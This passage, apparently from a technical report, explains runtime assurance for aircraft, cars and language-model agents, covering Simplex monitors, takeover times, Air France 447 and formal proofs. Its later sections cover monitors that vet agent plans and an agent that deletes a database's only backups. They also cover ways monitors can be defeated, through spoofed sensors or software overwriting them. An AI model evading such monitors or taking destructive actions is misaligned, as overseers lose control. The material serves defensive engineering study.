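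People also disagree about which incidents count as saves. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three F-22 incidents that the Air Force Safety Center considers saves, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one, from June 2020. In one of the disputed cases, in 2016, a disoriented pilot was descending at 9,400 feet per minute when an alert sounded, and he recovered by himself. The Safety Center credits the software because it judges that he would probably not have noticed in time without the alert. That judgement is harder to make for the F-22 because its simpler version of the software uses a fixed minimum altitude that the pilot sets, and Lockheed Martin could not get the data it needed for its usual analysis.

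The count covers only successes, and leaves out false recoveries, cases where pilots switched the system off and collisions it failed to prevent. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If these recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the true failure rate would be below about one in 550 with 95% confidence. Test pilots who deliberately dive at the ground do not reproduce every real emergency, but this evidence is much stronger than the evidence for most of the systems described so far.

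### The pilot as second backup

The ASTM standard includes an example in which a person has both roles in one aircraft. A learning autopilot flies it, RTA bounds the autopilot, and the pilot is the backup if RTA is not enough. This order makes sense because the monitor can react in a fraction of a second, while the pilot can deal with situations that nobody programmed the monitor to handle.

This arrangement could bring better autopilots to small aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a 2016 proposal to bound cheap, commercially available autopilots in this way, with early experiments on piloted and unpiloted aircraft. They also conclude from it that engineers need not treat the autopilot as a complete black box and can take partial credit for testing its maker has already done.

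But the pilot is a useful second backup only when there is enough time to take over. If the autopilot and its monitor both fail and the aircraft starts descending at 50 m/s from 300 metres above the ground, it will hit the ground in six seconds. A pilot who needs four seconds to notice the problem and take the controls will begin the recovery at 100 metres. Under the standard's coverage rule, a designer could count the pilot as a backup at 300 metres only after showing that the remaining 100 metres are enough to recover.

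Relying on the autopilot also erodes the skills that a backup pilot needs, because the better the autopilot works, the less practice the pilot gets. A US safety committee for private and light aviation has warned that overreliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal collisions with the ground (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*).

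Some aircraft use automation as the backup for the pilot. Garmin's Autoland takes over a light aircraft when the pilot stops responding, flies to a suitable airport and lands. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* describes its first real use, near Denver in December 2025, after a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and, according to the aircraft's owner, were ready to resume control if the system malfunctioned, but they let the system land the plane. They were well placed to act as a second backup because they were alert, knew what the automation was doing and had several minutes to watch it.

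### How long drivers take to resume control

Drivers of automated cars often lack those advantages. Researchers have measured the consequences in many driving simulator experiments, in which a car drives itself until it signals the participant to take over.

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of takeover time. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for different test conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or tablet or doing another task that required their eyes. They were faster in urgent situations, when the takeover request included a sound or vibration instead of being purely visual, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Conditions with longer averages also had a wider spread, so the slowest drivers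 in those conditions were further above the average.

Drivers take over faster in an emergency, so times measured in urgent tests understate how long they take when nothing is urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people to resume control at 70 miles an hour when there was no danger. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Participants typically took about six seconds if they had been reading and four and a half if they had no other task. The ten-second minimum in UN Regulation 157 would be enough for most of these drivers, but not for the slowest.

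A fast response can also be a poor one. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds decided faster but generally drove worse. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, followed drivers for longer after the takeover and found they needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers more than a kilometre in that time.

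These experiments probably underestimate real takeover times. Participants know that researchers are watching them, and many expect a takeover request within minutes, while a commuter may go months without one. But some people may respond less urgently in a simulator than on a road because they are in no real danger.

### Air France 447

The most closely studied failure of a sudden handover occurred on 1 June 2009, on an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to the French investigators' 2012 report, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected at 02:10, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight computers also switched to alternate law, a mode without stall protection.

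The captain had left the cockpit for a rest a few minutes before. Two co-pilots now had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet, at night, in turbulence and without a reliable airspeed. The investigators reconstructed what followed:

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pilot flying takes control, corrects a roll and raises the nose. The aircraft begins to climb |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins near 38,000 feet. The pilot applies full thrust and keeps pulling back |
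| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea |

The wrong airspeed readings lasted for about a minute at most. The crew did not mention the stall warning, and the pilot flying mostly kept the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The warning also misled them, because the computers rejected angle-of-attack measurements when the indicated speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back, which made the correct action seem to be the cause of the problem.

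The captain had not seen the situation develop, and when he arrived, his two colleagues could not explain it. He still had more than two and a half minutes, which was enough time, but he lacked context. The co-pilots had been there from the start but had never trained for unreliable airspeed and manual flying at high altitude.

A sudden handover can go as badly as it did in this accident, but it usually does not end in disaster. The investigators also examined 13 earlier cases in which airliners lost airspeed information in cruise, and the crews kept control in all of them. The accident alone therefore can't be used to estimate how often such handovers fail.

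### Whether an intermediate mode gives people time

Air France 447's autopilot went from full control to none in an instant, although the aircraft still had valid measurements of pitch and bank. In principle, a restricted autopilot could have held the last safe pitch and thrust for a minute while the crew worked out what had failed. Pilots learn to do something close to this by hand when they have no reliable airspeed, and a minute would have covered most or all of the period of false readings. But a fixed pitch and thrust do not suit some conditions, such as severe turbulence or a failed engine. The designer would need to prove in which conditions the mode was safe, and no test has shown that it would have saved this flight.

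Suppose a car's system detects a fault when an obstacle is 250 metres ahead. At 130 km/h, the car reaches the obstacle in seven seconds, which is too little time for many of the drivers in the simulator experiments. If the car had already slowed to 72 km/h because of an earlier, milder problem, the driver would have 12.5 seconds.

Extra time helps more if the driver knows that a handover is coming. Merat and colleagues compared handovers at regular intervals with handovers triggered after the driver had looked away from the road for a certain time. Drivers looked at the road more consistently with the predictable handovers, and their steering was more stable after about ten seconds. An intermediate mode could give advance notice, for instance by slowing the vehicle and displaying "camera dirty, please get ready".

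The case that intermediate modes also provide context is weaker. It rests on research such as Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues' *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while it worked. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation performed worse and understood the situation less well. These effects were most likely when the automation chose actions for people instead of only giving them information.

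In those experiments, less automation meant more work for the person, which kept them involved. But an automated car that slows down still does all the driving. Its driver can keep reading whether the car is going 72 km/h or 130, and may know no more about the traffic at the handover. To stay aware of the traffic, the driver would need a task in the slower mode, such as watching the road or confirming each lane change.

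### Mode confusion

Every additional mode also gives people another chance to misunderstand what the automation is doing. This is called *mode confusion*: someone acts correctly for one mode while the system is in another.

In January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The autopilot could descend either at a chosen angle or at a chosen vertical speed, and pilots set both with the same knob. Investigators thought the crew had probably wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees, which corresponded to about 800 feet per minute. In vertical speed mode, the same setting commanded 3,300 feet per minute. The display showed "-33" instead of "-3.3", which was easy to miss.

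Air France 447 offers less direct evidence. One co-pilot read out the message about alternate law, so the crew had been told that the protections had changed. The investigators still thought the pilot flying might have believed the aircraft could not stall, which is true in normal law. They also found that the flight director, a display that shows a pilot how to steer, may have encouraged his mistake. It disappeared and reappeared several times, sometimes with guidance to climb. A message that names a mode is evidently of little use if the pilot does not immediately know what that mode requires.

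Adding modes quickly increases the number of possible transitions. A system with two modes has two transitions, one in each direction, while a system with four modes can have 12. If each mode changes the person's duties, the person has to remember what every transition requires, often when something has just gone wrong.

But intermediate modes need not change those duties. If a fault limits an automated car to 72 km/h and the car still does all the driving, a driver who misses the message may be puzzled by the low speed but doesn't need to do anything. If the car keeps control of its speed but hands over the steering, the risk is much greater, because nobody will be steering if the driver misses the message. A designer can therefore tighten the limits on the automation in many steps, but should divide the work between car and driver in as few ways as possible, each with an unmistakable signal.

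Giving the driver more to do improves awareness but adds a duty that the driver can overlook. One compromise is to ask for attention first and transfer control later. The car slows down but keeps steering, asks the driver to watch the road, and uses a camera to check that the driver is doing so. If the driver does not respond, the car is still in control and can look for a safe place to stop.

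## What the guarantee depends on: models, sensors and a protected monitor

When no person can take over, safety rests on the monitor and the backup controller. The proof behind them is conditional. It shows that a system that starts in its safe set stays there as long as five premises hold:

| Premise | How it can fail for the car approaching a wall |
|---|---|
| The model covers everything the real system might do | The road is wet, so the car brakes less strongly than the model predicts |
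| The state estimate is accurate | The sensors do not detect the wall |
| The monitor meets its deadline | Other software occupies the processor, and a check comes one second late, which costs 20 metres at 20 m/s |
| The backup controller works | The computer that runs it crashes |
| The primary controller cannot alter the monitor or the backup | A faulty update overwrites the switching threshold |

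Researchers often take some of these premises for granted. For example, the Simplex case study in *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) assumes that the backup controller has no faults and that there is no attacker.

A failed premise leads to an accident only if the primary controller also sends an unsafe command. If a premise fails on one trip in 1,000 and the controller sends an unsafe command on one trip in 100, both happen on one trip in 100,000, provided the two are independent. But they can share a cause, such as fog that degrades both the primary controller's cameras and the monitor's laser scanner.

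*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of preliminary NASA recommendations meant to inform regulators, recommends that the monitor and backup keep working under conditions that disable the primary controller. It also recommends that developers continue to assure the primary controller in the usual way. The ASTM standard for aircraft, by contrast, advocates runtime assurance for functions that have not gone through that process. The arithmetic supports Brat and Pai's second recommendation, since halving the number of dangerous commands also halves the number of times a false assumption behind the guarantee matters.

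### Models and robust safe sets

To allow for errors in the model, engineers replace its single prediction with a range of possible outcomes. A set $C$ is *robustly control invariant* if every state in it has a command that keeps the system in the set, whatever disturbance occurs:

$$\forall x \in C \;\; \exists u \in U \;\; \forall w \in W: \quad F(x,u,w) \in C$$

$U$ is the set of available commands, $W$ is the set of disturbances that engineers allow for, such as wind or poor grip, and $F$ is the model that gives the next state. The controller has to choose $u$ without knowing $w$, so the same command must work for every disturbance in $W$.

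Suppose a wet road halves the car's braking from 5 to 2.5 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s then takes 80 metres instead of 40. A monitor with the dry-road model switches to the backup 40 metres from the wall, the backup brakes as hard as it can, and the car still hits the wall at 14 m/s (51 km/h). A safe set that is robust on both surfaces assumes the weaker braking, $v^2 \le 5d$. It prevents the collision, but on a dry road the monitor intervenes 40 metres earlier than necessary.

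The monitor could instead keep one envelope for each surface and switch between them. Switching from wet to dry is safe, because the wet envelope lies inside the dry one. Switching from dry to wet is difficult. A car 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s is safe on a dry road, but the wet envelope allows only 15.8 m/s at that distance. If the road becomes wet there, the car hits the wall at 12 m/s even under full braking. The monitor therefore has to lower the speed limit before the car reaches the wet stretch.

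A robust set covers only the disturbances in $W$. If ice reduces braking to 1 m/s², the car needs 200 metres to stop.

Engineers can treat small measurement errors the same way. If the distance reading can be one metre too long and the speed reading 0.5 m/s too low, a dry-road monitor that reads 20 m/s has to switch at 43 metres. But no margin helps if the sensors fail to detect the wall.

### A second, simpler perception system

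*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews published investigations of four fatal crashes of cars under automated control. In three, the software did not detect a lorry or a crash barrier ahead. In the fourth, it reclassified a pedestrian and then ignored them. A monitor that relied on the same software would have missed these obstacles too.

Perception Simplex therefore gives the monitor its own way of detecting obstacles, which leaves out everything that avoiding a collision does not require. The monitor does not need to know whether an obstacle is a car or a person, only how far away it is and which line on the road the car must not cross. It works as follows:

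1. A *LiDAR* scanner on the roof measures distances with a vertical stack of laser beams.
2. The monitor calculates the slope between the points that neighbouring beams hit, starting from the ground in front of the car.
3. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the monitor treats the point as part of an obstacle.
4. It compares these obstacles with the ones that the learned driving software has reported. If the software has missed one that the car could hit before it can stop, the monitor brakes to a halt.

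These steps are plain geometry, so engineers can calculate in advance which obstacles the monitor will always detect. An obstacle at distance $x$ needs a height of at least $kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the scanner and the settings. For a given minimum height, this yields a guaranteed detection distance and therefore a safe speed:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

$D$ is the detection distance minus a safety margin, $a$ the car's braking deceleration and $L$ the computing delay. The limit was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) for a simulated car that brakes at 7.5 m/s² and has to detect the back of a saloon. That speed corresponds to a detection distance of about 21 metres, although the scanner has a range of 100 metres. On a road that halved the braking, the limit would fall to about 12.5 m/s.

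The speed limit also falls in poor visibility. Bansal and colleagues estimate, as a rule of thumb, that haze cuts the scanner's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The formula gives a limit of about 12 m/s for a range of 10 metres. At a range of one metre there is no guarantee, because the method has to start from a point on the ground and the lowest beam first reaches the ground about four metres ahead.

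A monitor that kept recalculating this limit would provide an intermediate mode in which the driving software continues the trip at a lower speed. The design includes the speed limit and the emergency stop, but the simulations did not enforce the speed limit.

#### Tests on recordings and in simulation

Bansal and colleagues first ran the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's published sensor recordings. They counted 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, and the detector caught 7,402 of them according to an automatic comparison. They inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss, attributing 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had split into two parts.

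This is good evidence that the geometry works in clear weather. But the designers judged their own system's doubtful cases, and the same obstacles appear in many consecutive frames, so there were fewer independent tests than the count suggests. The designers also left out about 5,000 objects that were too close for the roof scanner.

Bansal and colleagues simulated 2,400 runs in which the car started at 5 to 40 m/s with a vehicle 10 to 100 metres ahead. In a third of the runs, they deleted that vehicle from the driving software's output. Below the safe speed, the results were identical to those of a car that braked from the first moment, which is the best any monitor could achieve. Above it, the car collided more often than in this best case. The guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away, so it does not apply to a pedestrian who steps into the road.

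### When the monitor may use the learned software

Perception Simplex can stop the car for obstacles that are not in its way, because the monitor has no information about where the lanes are. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with two links between the monitor and the learned software.

The monitor sends its constraints back to the driving software through the first link. If it rejects a command, it sends the location of the missed obstacle and requests a new command. It then checks the new command and brakes only if that one is also unsafe. The safety proof still holds because every command must pass the check before it reaches the car.

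The second link is more controversial, since the monitor uses information from software that nobody can verify. It takes the lane boundaries from the learned software and responds according to where the obstacle is:

- In the car's own lane, it brakes to a halt.
- In a neighbouring lane, it only releases the throttle.
- Further away, it ignores the obstacle.

Releasing the throttle is a graded restriction, because the car slows down while the driving software continues the trip.

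Bansal and colleagues allow the monitor to use a learned function only if it is independent of the one being checked, meaning neither feeds into the other. They rule out a processing stage before obstacle detection, because one fault there could corrupt both the driving software and the monitor. They also exclude functions after obstacle detection, because using them would create a feedback loop that the analysis does not cover.

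Under this condition, the monitor still catches every missed obstacle that Perception Simplex covers, as long as the lane boundaries are correct. If both lane detection and obstacle detection fail, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex. Suppose the software misses a stationary lorry ahead and misplaces the lane boundary so that the lorry seems to be in the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake, but Synergistic Simplex would only release the throttle.

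Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane fault leads directly to an unsafe action, $f_2$ the same for an obstacle fault, and $f_3$ the probability that a lane fault misleads the monitor. If both functions have failed, the probabilities of an unsafe action are:

| Design | Formula | With all three at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | $f_1$ | 50% |
| Synergistic Simplex | $f_1 + f_2f_3(1-f_1)$ | 62.5% |
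| Driving software alone | $f_1 + f_2(1-f_1)$ | 75% |

Bansal and colleagues reply that safe driving requires correct lane detection anyway, just as every design assumes that the brakes work. The comparison is fair for a car that drifts out of its lane, but weaker for the lorry, which the older monitor would have avoided. Independence is also harder to achieve than the definition suggests, because the lane and obstacle detectors in their tests use the same camera and laser data, and a damaged sensor could affect both. The analysis assumes that sensors do not fail.

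#### What the two links achieved

For the lane link, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road, so that the simulated car behaved as if it had not seen the obstacle. Each design had ten runs in each situation:

| Design | Collisions with an obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed with an obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
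| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 | 7 |

No car collided in the second situation. Completed trips took about 15 seconds with either monitor and 10.5 seconds without one. The lane link clearly reduced unnecessary stops, but only in one simple scene with good weather and no other traffic.

The driving software in these runs could not accept constraints, so the researchers tested the first link in a different simulator, with a planner that could. The car completed 29 of 39 routes there with an obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car was close enough for the monitor to brake. The two links have not yet worked together in one car, even in simulation.

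### Protecting the monitor from the software it checks

In early Simplex designs, the primary controller, monitor and backup all ran as programs on the same computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes how a fault in the operating system can then crash the monitor or the backup and so remove the protection. System-Level Simplex, which Stanley Bak and colleagues presented in 2009, moved the monitor and backup to a separate chip.

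Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012), in *S3A*, used this separation to defend against attackers. Their main example was Stuxnet, malware that reprogrammed industrial controllers. In one case it ran a motor meant for 807 to 1,210 Hz at 1,410 Hz and then at 2 Hz, while operators saw normal readings. With S3A, even an attacker with administrator rights on the main computer cannot change the monitor or the backup on the separate chip.

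The chip also measures how long the control program takes to run. Simple control programs take almost the same time in every cycle, so an attacker's added code causes a noticeable delay. In a prototype that balanced an inverted pendulum, Mohan and colleagues could detect changes as small as 0.6 microseconds, which reveals an intrusion before the pendulum moves abnormally. The timing check would work less well for a driving program whose computing time varies with the traffic, but the separation would still protect the monitor.

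S3A assumes that only authorised engineers have access to the trusted chip and that nobody updates the system remotely. A car that receives updates over the internet does not meet the second assumption. Its manufacturer would have to keep the monitor out of ordinary updates or protect the monitor's updates separately.

Isolation can also help the monitor meet its deadline. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) combines Simplex with containers (isolated software compartments) to protect drones against denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system so that it cannot respond in time.

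#### False sensor data

A separate chip does not protect against false measurements. If an attacker adds 30 metres to every distance reading, a dry-road monitor will not brake until the car is within 10 metres of the wall. An attacker can also simulate an obstacle. The monitor would then follow its rules and stop the car, perhaps in the fast lane of a motorway. *Perception Simplex* explicitly excludes attacks on the laser scanner.

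Brat and Pai recommend that the monitor confirm that its inputs are valid and trusted. One way is to test whether a measurement is physically possible. A vehicle approaching a wall at 20 m/s gets about 10 metres closer in half a second, so a distance reading that jumps from 60 to 90 metres in that time must be wrong. But if the test allows small discrepancies, an attacker could increase the error by one metre at each half-second check and reach 20 metres in ten seconds.

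Comparing independent sensors is more reliable. With two distance sensors, the monitor can use the shorter reading. It then still detects the wall if one sensor overestimates the distance, but an underestimate from either can cause a needless stop. With three, it can use the middle reading, so a single faulty sensor causes neither a missed wall nor a needless stop as long as the other two are accurate. Satellite navigation receivers in aircraft already use extra satellite signals to detect a faulty one, which Brat and Pai count as a form of RTA.

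### NASA's proof for an untrusted controller

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, turned the Simplex guarantee into a general theorem and checked it with PVS, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. It uses three conditions:

- $S$ is the safety rule, such as "the car has not hit the wall".
- $M$ is the condition that the monitor checks.
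- $G$ is a handover condition, from which the backup can still keep the system safe.

To apply the theorem to a particular system, engineers have to prove three statements:

1. At the start, $S$ holds, and so does $M$ or $G$.
2. If $M$ holds at one check, the system stays safe until the next check whatever the primary controller does, and if $M$ no longer holds by then, $G$ does.
3. From any state in which $G$ holds, the backup controller maintains $S$ from then on.

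For the car at 20 m/s, with a check every half second and acceleration of up to 2 m/s², $M$ could be the 54-metre threshold and $G$ the 40-metre stopping distance.

In NASA's braking example, the primary controller is a black box, and the proof relies only on an upper bound on its acceleration. The result therefore holds even if the controller is a neural network, a faulty program or a program that always accelerates towards the wall.

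The proof also showed how often the monitor has to check. Suppose the car starts at rest, 80 metres from the point it must not pass, and can accelerate and brake at 5 m/s². The longest permitted interval between checks is four seconds. In that time the car can reach 20 m/s and cover 40 metres, which leaves the 40 metres it needs to stop.

The theorem assumes that the primary controller can affect only the vehicle's motion. The proof does not cover a program that could also delete the monitor or disable the brakes, so designers need security isolation like that of S3A to make the assumption true. PVS confirms that the conclusion follows from the model, but not that the model's assumptions, such as a dry road, hold in practice.

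To address part of this gap, Brat and Pai recommend that developers show that the operating conditions they assumed match the real ones, and that the backup is safe when started from any viable state in which the monitor might switch to it. They also recommend matching the strictness of the evidence to the severity of the worst accident the monitor is meant to prevent.

Experience with Auto GCAS casts doubt on their suggestion that a higher rate of false alarms may be tolerable for a more safety-critical monitor, at least when pilots can switch the system off.

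### What each additional mode costs to verify

The basic theorem covers only the switch to the backup. For returning control, Slagel, White and colleagues' *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* adds a fourth statement to prove, that $M$ holds whenever the backup gives up control. A separate rule addresses whether control ever returns, but it shows only that at least one possible run gets back to a state in which $M$ holds, not that every run does.

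In one of their examples, a fixed-wing drone must stay inside a circular airspace. The primary controller flies in the inner part. Once the monitor detects the drone in the surrounding warning zone, the backup turns it back towards the centre. The warning zone must be as wide as the distance flown between two checks plus twice the turn radius. For a drone flying at 30 m/s with one check a second and a turn radius of 92 metres, that is 214 metres. If a fault limits the drone's bank angle and increases the turn radius to 252 metres, the zone must be 534 metres wide. A mode for this fault therefore needs a smaller inner area, and the drone must already be inside that area when the mode begins.

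Engineers also have to verify the transitions between modes, as Jäger and colleagues showed with their delivery robot. Six modes can have up to 30 transitions. The designer can reduce this to 14 by allowing only moves between neighbouring modes and an emergency switch from any mode to the backup.

Some intermediate modes need no new safety proof. NASA's theorem holds for anything the primary controller does within its bounds, including driving under a lower speed limit. If the same monitor and backup remain active in every mode, the existing proof covers them all, even if the software that sets the speed limit is faulty. The limit then serves only to make interventions rarer. On the wet road, however, safety depends on the lower limit, so engineers have to verify the component that enforces it and when it takes effect.

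#### Combining separately verified parts

Engineers can reduce this work by verifying each part against a contract. A speed limiter might guarantee that the car never exceeds 14 m/s within 40 metres of the wall. The braking system might guarantee a stop within 40 metres from any speed up to 14 m/s, provided the road allows a deceleration of at least 2.5 m/s². Because the limiter guarantees the speed that the braking contract requires, engineers can replace it with another that meets the same contract without repeating the proof for the brakes.

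However, Phan and colleagues warn that protecting each component with its own Simplex does not make the whole system safe, because the components interact. Suppose a car's tyres can provide at most 5 m/s² of acceleration in any direction. Braking at 5 m/s² is safe alone, and so is swerving at 4 m/s². If one component brakes while another swerves, the two manoeuvres together require 6.4 m/s², and the car skids. The contracts would have to divide the available grip between the two components. A single protective wrapper around the whole system avoids this problem, but Phan and colleagues note that this approach makes design and verification harder.

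Another option is to nest one protected system inside another. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses the hazards of a proposed flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft in formation with a piloted one. A safety filter corrects the network's commands to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a geofence. An outer monitor confines the experiment to a small part of the flight envelope and can switch off the network and its filter together. A safety pilot is the last backup. The outer monitor does not depend on how the filter works, so engineers can verify the monitor separately.

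NASA's framework does not yet cover designs of this kind. Slagel and colleagues leave systems with several backups or several Simplex structures to future work. Brat and Pai list complex mode-switching rules as a gap in their recommendations, because such rules could defeat both the monitor and the backup.

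## Runtime limits on software agents built on language models

A *language-model agent* acts mainly through software, whereas the controllers described so far steer vehicles, move robots or run pumps. It combines a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, with *tools*, which are programs the model can call to run code, send an email, make a payment or change a server's settings. The model reads the user's request, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step.

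Engineers can copy the basic structure of Simplex by letting the model only propose actions, while a separate component decides whether to carry them out. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing the advice that language models give in industry, uses this separation but does not claim the formal guarantees of a verified design. According to *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), how to adapt such designs to language models is still an open question, partly because agents fail through faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors.

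### State, rules and prediction

Two numbers describe the state of the car approaching a wall. For an agent that tidies a database, the state includes which files exist, which of them is the only backup, who else is using the database and what the user meant by the request. No sensor measures all of this, so a monitor has to work with a substitute for the full state.

In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that checks an agent's plan before any tool runs. For each step, the plan lists the tool, its inputs, the permissions it needs and whether the step can be undone. The monitor scored 0.95 out of 1 on the researchers' own test plans, using a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms. It scored only 0.59 on AgentHarm, a public collection of harmful and harmless tasks. Both kinds of task there often use the same tools, so the plan does not show which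 tasks are harmful.

The rules are also harder to write. "Stay 30 metres apart" is already a formula, but somebody has to turn "do not delete anything important" into a test that a computer can perform. The right rule also depends on the organisation. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of adjusting medication doses, which a research laboratory might allow an agent to do and a hospital might not.

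The effects of some actions are easy to predict. A $400 payment, for example, lowers a bank balance by $400. Predicting the effects of other actions requires understanding what they act on. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to free disk space and deletes a folder called "/backups/active/". It takes "active" to mean backups still in preparation, but the folder holds the database's only usable restore points. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, so a check of syntax and permissions would let it through.

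*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies the safe set itself to language model agents. It measures the margin in outcomes, such as a bank balance minus the user's monthly living costs, and defines the safe set as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Suppose the margin is $500 and the user's income just covers living costs. If a shopping agent signs a contract for $200 a month that the user cannot cancel, the margin is positive today but becomes negative in the third month. The state is therefore in the constraint set but outside the safe set, like the car two feet from the wall.

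No grid can cover every text an agent might read, so Pandya and colleagues train a language model to estimate the margin and choose a recovery action. They report that in simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, the model detected danger more reliably than existing filters without reducing task performance. Like the learned envelopes for drones, the estimate comes without a proof. It also depends on what the agent has read, so it will be wrong if the contract's cancellation terms are on a page the agent never opened.

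### Why stopping can be unsafe

The usual fallback for a language model is to refuse. Pandya and colleagues point out that refusing can cause harm, for example when an agent driving a car towards an obstacle at high speed refuses to steer.

Software has similar cases. Suppose an agent changes a database password that twelve services use, then updates the services one by one. If a monitor stops the agent after the fourth service, it leaves the other eight unable to connect. Stopping is safe only before the agent changes the password or after it updates the last service.

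The backup therefore has to finish the change or reverse it. Black-Box Simplex suggests one way to do this. Before the first step, the monitor could store a tested procedure for restoring the old password, then allow each further step only if that procedure would still work afterwards. Restoring a complete copy of the system is simpler, but it also erases any orders customers have placed since the agent made the copy.

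Some actions cannot be undone, such as publishing a document that others then read or deleting a file that has no copy. If such an action is harmful, it takes the system out of the viability kernel in a single step, so the monitor has to check it before execution, as with an insulin dose.

Agents have an advantage over vehicles because many of their actions can wait for a check. A car at 20 m/s travels 80 metres during a four-second check, but a payment can usually wait four seconds, or an hour if a person has to approve it. This makes slow checks practical, including checks by other language models.

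### AgentSpec

AgentSpec is a small programming language for writing an agent's rules. Each rule has three main parts:

- The *trigger* is an event, such as the agent being about to transfer money.
- The *check* is a list of conditions that must all be true, such as "the recipient is not a family member".
- The *enforcement* is the response.

The software can respond by stopping the task, asking the user whether to proceed, carrying out an action that the rule's author chose in advance, or telling the language model that it has broken a rule and having it plan a correction. The last option relies on the unverified model to choose the next action, so safety depends on the rules also catching a bad correction.

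Wang and colleagues tested rules that they had written by hand and rules written by o1, an older language model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT:

| Agent | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | Flagged 333 of 422 programs | Flagged 87% of risky code |
| Robot doing household tasks | Prevented every hazardous task | Missed about 29% of hazards |
| Automated car | Prevented violations in all 8 scenarios | Prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios |

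The hand-written rules reportedly caught over 90% of unsafe code, although 333 of 422 programs is 79%. The higher figure fits if one excludes two categories, totalling 58 programs, in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the expected flaw. Of the remaining 364 programs, the rules missed 31, and 22 of those were in the category of code that leaks information through side effects such as its running time.

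Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 flagged programs, judged 58 (17%) harmless and let them run. Every instruction in this test was risky, so the test does not show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming. The robot test did include safe tasks, and the share of these that the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. That drop is small compared with the benefit of preventing the hazards. However, the hand-written rules came from descriptions of the same risks that the tests contained, so the results are good evidence that such rules can stop known hazards but little evidence about unknown ones.

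The rules o1 wrote were often too narrow or too broad. Some protected only the files named in the examples. One banned the robot from pouring any liquid, which also prevented it from watering a plant.

The hand-written rule for the car is graded. When a vehicle ahead is within 10 metres, the rule increases the distances for following, giving way and overtaking, and the driving software continues the trip. The rule from o1 is all-or-nothing and makes the car stop suddenly if an obstacle is within five metres. A car braking at 5 m/s² can stop in that distance only from speeds up to about 7 m/s (25 km/h).

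Checking the conditions took less than three milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a typical coding task.

### Choosing how strongly to respond

In AgentSpec, whoever writes a rule chooses the response. NEXUS selects one of four responses to each plan: allow it, ask the user, send it back for revision or block it. It blocks a plan that has two critical violations. If a plan has only one, NEXUS blocks it when a statistical risk score is at least 0.75 and otherwise lets the user decide. For less serious violations, it asks the user or sends the plan back for revision.

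On 128 artificial test plans, NEXUS chose the response that the test's designers considered correct in 82 cases (64%), compared with 47 for its fixed rules alone. The two versions separated safe plans from unsafe ones equally well. In this test, detecting a dangerous plan was easier than choosing a proportionate response.

A graded response to one plan does not by itself limit the agent's authority over the next. Barrier filters have the same weakness. Hossain and colleagues added a record of repeated unsafe attempts and the permissions an agent accumulates during a session. So far they have tested it only on 120 sessions they wrote themselves.

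### Semantic Quorum Assurance

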